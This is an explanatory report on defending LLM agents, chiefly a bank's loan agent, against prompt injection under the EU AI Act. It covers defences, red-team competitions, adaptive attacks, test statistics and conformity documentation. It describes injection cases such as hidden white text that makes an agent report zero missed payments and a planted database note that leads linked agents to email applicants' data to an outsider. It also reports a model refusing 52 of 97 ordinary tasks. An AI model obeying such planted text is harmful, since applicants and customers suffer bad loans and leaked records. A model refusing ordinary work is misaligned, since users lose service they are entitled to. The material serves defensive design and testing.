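A provider can train the language model to resist planted instructions, filter what reaches the model, or restrict what the agent can do once someone has deceived it. Training and filtering make attacks less likely to succeed, while restrictions reduce the harm from those that do. No known training method or filter stops every attack, so a high-risk agent with valuable powers also needs restrictions, even though they can make it much less useful.

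### Training and filtering

Newer models resist standard attacks much better than older ones. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacks on each of five models, which worked as teams of agents on simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. Without further defences, the attack success rate was 36.1% for GPT-4.1, 1.5% for Claude Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5. They warn against treating the zero as immunity, because attackers who adapt to their target have had some success against every leading model.

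Resistance may also make a model less useful. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks even when nobody was attacking it. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect it refused because the test resembled a known attack scenario. If so, a bank would see fewer refusals, but it should check how often a model refuses on the bank's own files before choosing one.

Filters inspect or rewrite incoming text before the model reads it. An attacker then has to deceive both the filter and the agent, but Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues point out in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) that this does not guarantee that attacks will fail. Filters can also block harmless documents. At a bank that receives 10,000 documents a day, a filter that wrongly stops 1% of them would hold up 100.

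Removing a model's ability to take an action is a stronger safeguard than telling it not to. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) gave three models a list of permitted tools and banned all others, but up to 37% of adversarial attempts still succeeded. When software hid the forbidden tools from the models, unauthorised calls fell to zero.

### Least privilege

Security engineers use the term "least privilege" for giving a program only the powers its task needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the principle to agents at five levels. For the loan agent, they could work like this:

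- Tools: the agent has no tool for closing accounts or moving money.
- Steps: it can use email when a document is missing, but not while it is scoring.
- Arguments: it can query the credit register only about the person applying.
- Data: the register returns debts and missed payments, not the full record.
- Delegation: the fraud-checking service receives the documents but no access to lending records.

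*Progent* (2025) tested rules of this kind on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks and attacks. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. A cruder defence that allowed or blocked whole tools, regardless of their arguments, stopped fewer attacks and reduced the number of tasks completed by more. On a second set of tests, the rules reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones.

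Least privilege cannot remove a power the task requires. The loan agent has to produce a score, and the applicant who used white text wants a better one.

### Separating the reader from the decider

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing an agent between two language models. A privileged model plans the work from the user's request and never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model processes that text but has no tools. Its output goes into named variables, which the privileged model can pass on without access to their contents.

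CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, builds on this idea. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, the agent works as follows:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It gives untrusted text to the quarantined model.
3. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it.
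4. Before each tool call, it checks the tags against security rules. A bank's rule might forbid emailing anything from the credit register to anyone but the person it concerns.

A planted instruction cannot add a step to an existing program, but it can still falsify a value or influence which branch runs.

Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task performance vary. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), it eliminated nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that on 112 multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models and 13.4 points for the two strongest. Those tasks involved several agents, so the results are probably the better guide for a provider that links agents together. The privileged model must also write its program before it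 sees any data, which stronger models do better.

Linking agents creates another weakness. Peters-Gill and colleagues protected three agents with CaMeL and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. A coordinating agent included a summary of the database in its message to a third agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. They propose sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In their tests, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with separate channels. The separate channels reduced task completion on the professional tasks by another 3.2 points.

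### Tracking data and restricting its form

Information-flow control labels data, for example as "untrusted" or "only the applicant may read this". Anything the agent derives from several inputs inherits all their restrictions. Software then blocks an important action if untrusted data could have influenced the decision to take it.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) tested such a system, FIDES, on AgentDojo. FIDES stopped every attack that would have broken its rules, but the agent completed far fewer banking tasks with it. In 44% of those tasks, the agent had to choose its next action based on the content of untrusted data, which the rules restrict. These results are from GPT-4o, which is now an old model. A stronger model completed more tasks.

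*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test, which used GPT-6.2 Sol and tracked every file and web page that the agent's commands read. The researchers assumed that an attacker fully controlled the model as soon as it saw planted text, and still no attack succeeded. The agent completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data. When a task combined untrusted content with confidential data, it completed only 6 of 27 runs without a person to approve blocked actions, and 21 with a simulated approver who never made a mistake. The loan agent always faces this combination, because it reads strangers' documents and confidential credit records.

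A provider can also restrict the form of the data. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the quarantined model pass on only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list, because data in these forms cannot contain an instruction. The restriction did not reduce the success rate of an agent that arranged meetings, since a meeting time can be chosen from a list. An agent that repaired software succeeded a third less often, because much of the useful information in a bug report is in its wording.

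| Defence | Model and tasks | Successful attacks, before and after | Tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-privilege rules (*Progent*) | AgentDojo | 39.9% to 1.0% | About the same |
| FIDES | GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 152 to 0, all areas | 98.8% to 52.5%, banking |
| Flowsh, no approver | GPT-6.2 Sol, office work | 100% to 0% | 94.1% to 58.8% |
| Typed data (Jacob and colleagues) | GPT-4o, arranging meetings | 63.0% to 0% | 90.0% to 91.0% |
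| Typed data (Jacob and colleagues) | GPT-5.2, repairing software | 98.9% to 0% | 68.3% to 45.0% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the tasks and attacks differ, but they suggest that the size of the trade-off depends heavily on how much the agent has to decide from untrusted free text.

### Six published design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six ways of building an agent accordingly:

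- Action selector: the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results.
- Plan-then-execute: the model commits to a list of actions before it reads anything untrusted.
- Map-reduce: a separate model without dangerous tools reads each document and returns a restricted result, which a program or another model combines with the rest.
- Dual LLM: this is Willison's division between a privileged and a quarantined model.
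- Code-then-execute: the model writes a program in advance, as in CaMeL.
- Context minimisation: the system deletes the user's request from the model's input before the model writes its answer, so instructions in the request can't affect the wording.

The evidence for these patterns is ten case studies rather than measurements. The case closest to the loan agent is a tool for screening CVs. An isolated model reduces each CV to fields such as years of experience, and a separate step then ranks the candidates. An applicant can still exaggerate their own experience but cannot plant an instruction that marks down everyone else.

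### What a human overseer can catch

Article 14 of the Act requires the provider to design a high-risk agent so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the agent's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
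- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- stop the agent so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

The safe state is simple for the loan agent, because applications can wait in a queue. An agent that operates electricity switches may be halfway through a sequence when someone stops it, so its provider has to work out in advance which switch positions are safe.

Article 14(2) directs oversight particularly at risks that persist despite the other requirements. An approval button is therefore a poor substitute for a restriction that the provider could have built, and evidence on how people use such buttons supports this conclusion. Kim and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that users of its coding agent approve about 93% of requests and pay less attention as requests accumulate. The falling attention is more worrying than the approval rate, since most requests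 may well be harmless. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weaknesses in user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of those 105, the agent's actions were approved automatically.

Better information helps people reject an agent's unsafe requests. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. With an ordinary prompt, the volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests. This fell to 24% with a screen that repeated the user's restriction, named the exact action and explained what it would do in light of earlier steps. That screen also raised the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds and lowered approvals of harmless requests from 92% to 86%. With a plain log of the same facts, volunteers approved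 33% of the unsafe requests, but the difference between the log and the more detailed screen could be due to chance.

People are worse at noticing deception when nothing prompts them to be suspicious. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 participants did realistic jobs with agents that an attacker had compromised, including an agent that assessed CVs containing a hidden note. Only 8.6% noticed a deception. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study with 22 participants, supervision helped agents avoid manipulative web designs, but supervisors focused on the agent's current action and missed other cues.

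Article 14 requires the provider only to enable awareness of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe the division of responsibility between providers and deployers as asymmetric. The bank is both provider and deployer, so it cannot use that division to avoid responsibility.

Sometimes the content misleads the overseer too. If the agent followed the hidden sentence, a loan officer who reads only its summary will see no missed payments. The original page still shows them, so the officer should be able to see that page as well. This does not help if the page is a good forgery, or in a control room where every screen shows the same false reading. The overseer then needs evidence that the attacker could not alter, such as a credit register entry or a second sensor on a separate connection.

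### Redesigning the loan agent

The loan agent follows the same steps for every application, so the bank does not need a language model to plan them. In the redesign, an ordinary program runs the process, and a language model without tools reads each document separately. This combines plan-then-execute with map-reduce. The agent loses most of its original powers:

| Original power | After the redesign |
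|---|---|
| Writes its own emails to applicants | The program sends fixed requests for missing documents, with no customer data in them |
| Queries the credit register | The program makes one query about the applicant, and the language model never sees the reply |
| Sends documents to the fraud check and reads its report | The program sends them as data and accepts only "passed", "suspicious" or "unreadable" |
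| Writes the score and an explanation into lending records | The program records the score and builds the explanation from fixed sentences |
| Keeps free-text notes | The program stores typed values with their source and date |

The reader can return income, debts, the number of missed payments and the statement's dates as numbers within set limits. It chooses the document type, currency, type of employment and unit of the figures from lists. The unit is included because some payslips give figures in thousands. Names have to remain free text, so the program compares the name on each document with the one on the application form and passes on only whether they match. A letter explaining a period of illness goes straight to a loan officer.

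The hidden sentence can no longer make the agent email another customer's credit record, but it can still make the reader report zero missed payments, because zero is a valid number. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that false information can get through their defence in this way. The program therefore reads each document twice, once from the PDF's text and once from an image of the page, where white text on a white background does not show. Because a visible instruction could corrupt both readings, the program also compares the missed payments with the credit register, which the instruction could not change, and uses the higher figure.

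A loan officer must decide before the bank:

- lends more than €5,000, as before
- lends any amount when the two readings disagree, a figure is outside its limits or the fraud check does not return "passed"
- refuses a loan because of a register entry that the applicant disputes
- sends an email that is not one of the fixed requests
- changes an applicant's contact details or the account that will receive the money.

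The officer sees the page images and the register's figures next to the reader's output, with the reason for the referral at the top. A forged payslip that contradicts nothing else can still get someone a small loan. The bank can limit its losses from such loans by setting a daily cap on automatic lending and restricting repeat applications.

These measures correspond to the wording of Article 15 as follows:

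| Article 15 | Measure in the loan agent |
|---|---|
| Paragraph 4: technical redundancy | Second reading from the page image; register figures |
| Paragraph 4: backup or fail-safe plans | If a check is unavailable, automatic lending stops and applications wait for an officer |
| Paragraph 4: organisational measures | Rules on what officers review, and enough time to do it |
| Paragraph 5: prevent | A reader without tools; typed fields; fixed emails |
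| Paragraph 5: detect | Alerts when readings disagree or approvals rise suddenly |
| Paragraph 5: respond | The program switches off automatic lending after an alert |
| Paragraph 5: resolve and control | Staff find affected loans from the stored sources, rescore them and correct the records |

An agent that keeps more tools could respond to an attack in stages. The system in *SafeHarness* (2026) disables destructive tools when it detects an attack, and also disables network tools if the alert level rises.

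### What the redesign costs

Nobody has published a test of this design, so the bank would have to measure for itself how much accuracy it loses and how much delay it adds. Most applications resemble arranging meetings in that the important facts fit into fields, so the bank should lose little accuracy on salaried applicants with standard bank statements. Applications from self-employed people, recent immigrants and others with unusual documents will go to an officer more often and take longer. The bank should monitor these delays, since a security measure that mainly delays certain groups could create a fundamental-rights problem.

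Officers' time is likely to be the largest expense. Suppose the bank handles 1,000 small loan applications a month, and the new checks send 15% of them to an officer for ten minutes each. That adds 25 hours of work a month. Reading every document twice roughly doubles the cost of running the language model. Applicants also lose an assistant that could answer their questions by email, though the bank could offer a separate chatbot that has no access to the register or the lending records.

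This design would not work for the police case-file agent, because detectives need the wording of the messages. Its vendor can still run each search from a plan that the seized text cannot change, give the agent no tools that send or delete data, and link every line of the summary to the original text. These measures would not reveal a message that the agent's search had missed, so the vendor would also need a conventional keyword search of all the files, because such a search ignores any instructions in them.

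## Testing resistance to manipulation

The bank's redesigned loan agent ought to resist a sentence hidden in a bank statement, but nobody knows how often it will until skilled people have tried to deceive it. Article 9 of the Act requires tests against metrics and thresholds that the provider has set in advance. For an agent, the work has five steps:

1. Decide what the attacker wants, and what they can see and change.
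2. Build test cases from the agent's real work.
3. Choose the measures and thresholds, and write them down before the first run.
4. Let attackers who know the defences adapt to them.
5. Test again whenever the agent changes.

### The attacker and the test cases

The threat list gives the attackers' goals, such as hiding missed payments or obtaining someone else's credit record. The bank should test the agent against each goal separately, because the agent may resist attacks with one goal but not another, and the harm from a successful attack depends on the goal.

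The bank then decides what access to assume the attacker has. An applicant can write anything in a payslip but can't edit the lending policy. The bank should still assume that the attacker knows how the agent works, as security researchers usually do, since former employees can reveal it and rejected applicants can experiment. It also has to decide how many attempts the attacker gets in the test, bearing in mind that a limit on repeat applications does little against a gang that applies under 50 names.

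*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which the attacker controlled one piece of an email, file or web page, could read the agent's conversation up to that point, and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers rarely know so much, so the paper calls its results an upper bound for single-turn attacks. That is a little too strong, because a more skilled attacker with the same access could do better. The competition also left out attacks that build up over several turns, which matter for an agent that keeps notes between sessions.

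Test cases should resemble the agent's normal files. For the loan agent, that means salaried and self-employed applicants, foreign payslips and bad scans. The tester runs a clean and a manipulated copy of each file and compares what the agent records. This method works for false or slanted content as well as planted instructions. The grid vendor can do the same in a simulator by replaying a day's readings with some altered and checking whether the agent misses an overload. The police vendor can put known messages on a test phone and count how many the agent still finds after someone plants a note there.

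### Three measures

- The attack success rate is the number of attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wanted, divided by all attempts.
- Task success under attack is the share of attacked runs in which the agent still does its legitimate job correctly. It means little without the same figure for runs with no attack.
- Success within *k* attempts is the share of test cases in which at least one of *k* attempts works.

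The first measure, the attack success rate, depends on which attempts the tester counts. Participants in the competition made 271,588 attempts, asked for a verdict on 67,634 of them, and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate is therefore 3.2% of all attempts or 12.8% of those submitted for a verdict. Dziemian and colleagues used the 3.2% figure.

Most attacks also had to stay hidden to count as successful, meaning that the agent's final answer gave the user no sign of trouble. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the other criteria, so the attack success rate was 8.5%. For a leaked credit record, the 16% figure is the relevant one, because the harm is done even if the agent mentions the leak afterwards.

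The measured success rate also depends on how success is judged. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, the rate was 19.6% when a language model judged the attacks and 15.4% when fixed checks were used. Success is easier to judge for the loan agent because its reader returns numbers and choices from lists, which an ordinary program can compare with the true values.

### What happens when attackers adapt

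AgentDojo, released in 2024, made it common to report attack success alongside task success, and many researchers have tested new defences on its ready-made attacks. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker tailors to a particular defence.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Some of the defences were designed to stop planted instructions, and others to stop users from getting forbidden answers. The automated attackers proposed a text, scored how close it came to working, kept the best candidates and tried again. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Two defences that emphasise the user's request let through as little as 1% of AgentDojo's own attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. For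 a model specially trained to resist planted instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

Attackers often succeeded without knowing how the defence worked, though knowing helped. One defence runs the agent a second time on a dummy task and compares its actions in the two runs. An attacker who knew nothing about this defence succeeded 76% of the time, and one who knew the details succeeded 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 people. On a selected subset of cases, the human participants collectively succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

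These attackers had large computing budgets and could see the confidence scores of the filters they attacked. A loan applicant has neither advantage. The 12 defences relied on prompt wording, training, filtering or secret checks. None restricted what the agent could do, as the bank's redesign does, so the results are a reason to distrust filters but don't show that restrictions fail.

*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, commissioned for its widely used coding agent. An outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for that agent that worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample. He arranged the agent's environment so that its own sensible-looking steps led it to run his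 file, and he never told the model to do anything harmful.

### Two large competitions

Governments were involved in the largest public tests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on a contest sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and several AI companies. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people tried about 1.8 million times to make 22 models break their rules in 44 simulated jobs. They succeeded more than 62,000 times, and every model failed repeatedly. Attacks through outside data succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

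Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 strong attacks and ran them on 19 models. A single attack made the models break the rules in 20% to 60% of the jobs, and ten attacks were enough to make most models break the rules in nearly every job.

Dziemian and colleagues describe a competition that tested only indirect attacks. Its 464 participants attacked 13 models, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are far below 27.1%, but the difference isn't a clean measure of progress, because the scenarios differed and most attacks also had to stay hidden. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, so participants had not run out of ideas when it closed. Even Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

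The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models, whereas none of the sampled attacks that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 worked against Claude Opus 4.5. A provider therefore learns almost nothing about a strong model's resistance by testing it with attacks collected from weak ones. Attacks also often failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model, so a tester should run each attack several times before recording that the agent resisted it.

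### Figures for recent models

Anthropic publishes more detail than most developers. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the report released with the model, includes a benchmark of 1,804 attacks that the security firm Gray Swan selected from public competitions. It also reports tests with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which made 200 attempts on each scenario. The table shows the attack success rates with the models' extended reasoning switched on. The extra safeguards are mainly detectors that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

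| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.1 with extra safeguards | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's known attacks, within 15 attempts | 1.0% | – | 4.8% | – |
| Coding, earlier version of Shade | 9.26% | 2.05% | 2.68% | 0.39% |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade | 56.87% | 12.80% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Operating a computer by screen and mouse, Shade | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.18% | 0.18% |
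| Browsing, attacks written against an older model | 2.64% | 0% | 2.09% | 0% |

The two coding rows use the same 40 scenarios and differ only in the attacker. The stronger attacker raised the attack success rate against Opus 5 from 2.68%, which many buyers would accept, to 90.93%. The order of the two models also reversed, so a bank that had chosen between them on the earlier figures would have picked the one that did worse in the stronger test. Anthropic considers that test highly permissive because Gray Swan trained Shade on the same scenarios it then attacked. That is a fair reason not to read 90.93% as a forecast of real break-ins, but the same objection applies to the 2.68% from the earlier version.

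The Fable 5.1 figures also include answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which replaces Fable 5.1 when certain safety filters flag a request. In the stronger coding test, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 went through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Opus 4.8 answered requests in about half of the coding runs on Gray Swan's benchmark but in under 10% of those in which the agent used ordinary tools.

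The ordinary-tools part of that benchmark is the closest match for the loan agent. None of its known attacks worked on Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts. The adaptive tests in the card cover only coding and operating a computer by screen and mouse, so the bank would still need its own adaptive test on documents. Claude Opus 5.5, which followed on 22 September, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026).

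OpenAI's figures come from its own tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that 3.77% of indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol on average, compared with about 0.05% of direct ones. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October figure for the later GPT-6 Sol was 97.13% robustness, which would mean that about 2.9% of attacks succeeded. These figures cannot be compared with Anthropic's because the attackers and tasks differ.

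### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the bank runs 300 manipulated applications and the agent resists them all. The manipulation's true success rate, *p*, could still be above zero. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. This bound is roughly 3/*n*, or about 1% for 300 trials.

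At 1%, the chance that at least one of 100 hostile documents succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At a rate of 0.1% it would be about 10%, but showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a success. Every success raises the number:

| Successes in the test | Trials needed to put the upper bound at 1% | Trials needed to put it at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
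| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

The bank has to fix the number of trials beforehand. If it keeps adding trials until the result looks good, the bound no longer holds.

A bigger difficulty is that the runs may not be independent. In the test that Heaton describes, 720 clean runs would give an upper bound of about 0.4% if they were independent. But the runs were ten repeats of each of 72 scenarios. If repeats of a scenario nearly always have the same result, the test has only about 72 separate observations, and the bound rises to about 4%.

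The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The lower figures show that the outcomes were correlated. Some test cases evidently resisted almost every attack, while others failed after a few attempts. The same could be true of loan files. If 5% of the documents are scanned letters and the agent follows a planted instruction in 20% of those but in no others, the average rate is 1%. An applicant who discovers this weakness will send a scanned letter and face a success rate of 20%.

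Adaptive attackers undermine the calculation more thoroughly. The bound applies to attacks drawn from the same pool as those in the test, and an attacker who studies the agent draws from a different one. Rehberger's 60% to 80% did not contradict the arithmetic for the 720 runs, because the firm had not tried his kind of attack. More runs of the old attacks would have narrowed the bound without helping anyone find his. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concedes something similar about its alignment tests: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

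A provider should therefore report the rate on a large, varied set of attacks, with its upper bound. It should also describe the adaptive attempt: who attacked, for how long, what they knew, and what they achieved. This description has no neat confidence interval, but it is better evidence of how the agent would withstand a determined attacker.

### Results that mislead

Reliance on a fixed list of attacks is the easiest weakness in a test to spot. A reviewer can compare the date of the attacks with the date of the defence, and ask how many of the attacks the testers wrote after studying the defence. A public list may also contain only attacks that the agent's underlying model already resists. For example, the 95 attacks that Dziemian and colleagues released openly beat Qwen but none of the closed models they tested. A provider that used them to test an agent built on one of those closed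 models could expect almost none to succeed, however weak its own defences were.

Benchmarks also become less useful over time. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which presents an automated attacker, acknowledges that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, scoring so well that the tests no longer separate a strong defence from a weak one. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. In the Fable 5.1 card, the same model's figure was 4.8% after the benchmark gained new scenarios and 670 new attacks and its set-up was partly changed. The security company PromptArmor says that its own benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only one it knows of with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in such a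 finding, but if it is right, a zero for that model on any other benchmark is weak evidence that the model resists manipulation.

A reviewer can check for saturation by asking for the same test with the defences switched off. If the undefended agent also scores zero, the test can't show that the defences work.

Some providers may submit the model developer's figures instead of their own. Those figures come from tests in the developer's set-up, without the provider's tools, document reader or instructions, and results can differ greatly between set-ups. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 manipulation attempts in a coding test. When it operated a graphical interface without safeguards, however, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% with 200 attempts. Developers also choose what to test. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's card for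 GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks against connectors, the links between the model and outside services.

The run logs will show whether the provider tested the whole agent. They should contain real tool calls, and the model version and settings should match the released product. These details are easy to get wrong. Anthropic disclosed that earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had used the models' reasoning mode, because a default setting had changed and nobody had set the option explicitly.

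An agent can also achieve an attack success rate of zero by rejecting every document, but it would then be useless. Claude Fable 5's many refusals in the experiments on linked agents would look like excellent security if the report contained only attack figures. A reviewer should look for task success without attacks, task success under attack, and the number of refusals. *INFUSE* reports all three. For the loan agent, a referral to an officer counts as a refusal, so the bank should count how many honest applicants the agent refers.

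### Choosing a threshold

The bank can choose what attack success rate to test for based on the harm one successful attack would do. Suppose it receives 1,000 small applications a month and 1% of them contain planted text, or 120 a year. If 2% of those attacks succeed, the bank makes an average of between two and three loans a year that it should have refused. If each loan is at most €5,000, the average loss is at most €12,000 a year. The bank could reasonably accept this loss, and about 150 trials with no successful attacks would support a 2% bound.

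The same rate would be far too high for leaks of credit records, because each leak harms a customer who had no part in the application. If the bank would tolerate a 5% chance of at least one leak in a year with 120 attempts, the success rate would have to be below about 0.04%. Showing that would take about 7,000 independent trials without a leak, and the result could still be meaningless against an attacker who adapts.

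Removing the agent's ability to cause harm takes less work than sampling and is more convincing. The redesigned agent's reader has no email tool and never sees the register's reply. The bank can test that restriction by replacing the reader with a program that returns the most harmful values it can, and checking that no customer data leaks. This test assumes that the attacker already controls the model, so its result doesn't depend on how persuasive the planted text is. Sampling is then needed only for the remaining harms, such as a false count of missed payments.

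The grid agent is similar. If one wrong switching command could kill a member of a repair crew, no test of feasible size would justify relying on the language model alone. The vendor needs an interlock that works regardless of what the agent has read, and should concentrate its tests on that interlock. For the police agent, a single hidden message could decide a case, but detectives would also lose a great deal if the vendor withdrew the search tool. The threshold for this agent might limit how many relevant messages it misses compared with an ordinary keyword search.

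These thresholds rest on guesses about how often people will attack, and the guesses may be badly wrong. The bank should also calculate with a much higher attack rate. If 10% of applications contained planted text, a 2% success rate would mean 24 bad loans a year, and the daily cap on automatic lending would matter more than the test result.

No regulator or standards body has set a pass mark. One would give small providers a target, help authorities treat competitors alike, and prevent providers from choosing thresholds that flatter their own results. But a rule such as "below 1%" would mean little unless it also specified the attacker, because a provider could pass by testing against a weaker one. In the coding scenarios, Opus 5 with its extra safeguards would have passed against the earlier version of Shade, at 0.39%, and failed against the stronger one, at 18.21%. The acceptable rate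 also depends on the harm, which differs between a wrong loan decision and an electrocuted engineer, and any fixed set of attacks would soon be out of date.

A technical standard could instead specify the testing effort, including how many days experts spend attacking the agent, what they know about its defences, their computing budget and how many attempts they make. Providers would then report comparable results and justify their own thresholds. Until such a standard exists, providers can best protect themselves by writing down a threshold, and the harm calculation behind it, before testing.

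### When to test again

The bank should repeat the full test whenever it switches to a new language model, even if the developer describes the new model as safer. *INFUSE* found no consistent improvement in newer or more capable models. Attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, 8.4% against the much smaller GPT-5 Nano and 12.6% against the later GPT-5.4. Trials on the old model are weak evidence about the new one, so the bank can't add 100 new trials to 200 old ones and claim the bound for 300.

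The bank also needs to test changes to the standing instructions, tools, document reader or filters, but it can concentrate on the attacker's goals that those changes affect. For example, a new tool for changing an applicant's contact details gives an attacker a goal that no earlier test covered. The supplier can also change the agent without the bank's involvement, such as by changing a default setting or sending some requests to an older model. The bank should lock the model version where the supplier allows it and record which model answered each request.

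The bank should keep attacks that once worked in a permanent test set and run it after every change, because an update can reopen an old weakness. That set gradually becomes another fixed list, especially if developers use it to tune the defences. So the bank should also keep some test cases hidden from the developers, and bring in new attackers at regular intervals and whenever someone publishes a method that could work on its documents. It should keep the plan, thresholds, logs and failed runs of every round for the conformity file.

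## Assembling the conformity evidence and keeping it valid

The bank now has a design and test results for its loan agent. Before putting the agent into service, the bank must assemble a file showing that the agent meets the Act's requirements and sign a declaration taking responsibility for that claim. Nobody outside the bank has to read the file before then. An authority may ask for it years later, perhaps after someone has deceived the agent, so the file must make sense to a reader who never met the people who built the agent.

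### Who assesses the agent

Under Article 43(2), providers of systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III use internal control, which means that they assess themselves. This applies to the loan agent, the grid agent that operates switches and a police agent that ranks suspects. Annex VI requires the provider to check three things:

1. The quality management system complies with Article 17.
2. The technical documentation shows that the agent meets the requirements for high-risk systems.
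3. The development process and the monitoring after release match that documentation.

Biometric systems, in point 1, are the exception. Their provider may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards or, where they exist, common specifications, which are technical rules adopted by the Commission. Otherwise a notified body, an outside organisation designated by a Member State, must assess the system. For police biometrics, the supervising authority takes that role. If the AI Office has exclusive competence over the system, the new Article 75(1e) makes it responsible for any outside assessment, which it must pass on to a notified body.

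AI in regulated products is assessed under the conformity procedure in the product's own law. Some of these laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43(3), a manufacturer may do this only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A toy maker that wants to avoid an outside assessment therefore has to wait until those AI standards or specifications are available.

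Self-assessment is a weak check on resistance to manipulation, because the bank chooses the attackers, sets the threshold and judges the result. A notified body would not necessarily do better, since few people have experience testing agents. The bank can reduce the problem by hiring outside attackers and having staff who did not build the agent review the file.

### What goes into the file

Article 17 requires providers to have a quality management system, which includes written policies and procedures for designing, testing, changing and monitoring their AI systems. The most useful procedures against manipulation are those for managing modifications, testing before and after release, and assigning responsibility for each task. The amended Article 17(2) makes the quality management system proportionate to the provider's size, but a small provider must still protect people to the level the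 Act requires.

The technical documentation describes the agent itself. Annex IV lists its contents, and the loan agent's resistance to manipulation comes up in most of them:

| Part of Annex IV | What the bank should include |
|---|---|
| General description (point 1) | The agent's version, and its links to the credit register and fraud check |
| Third-party components (2(a)) | The licensed language model, its settings and what its developer disclosed |
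| Design and architecture (2(b) and (c)) | Why the document reader has no tools, and what the bank gave up for this |
| Planned changes (2(f)) | Which updates the bank expects and how it will test them |
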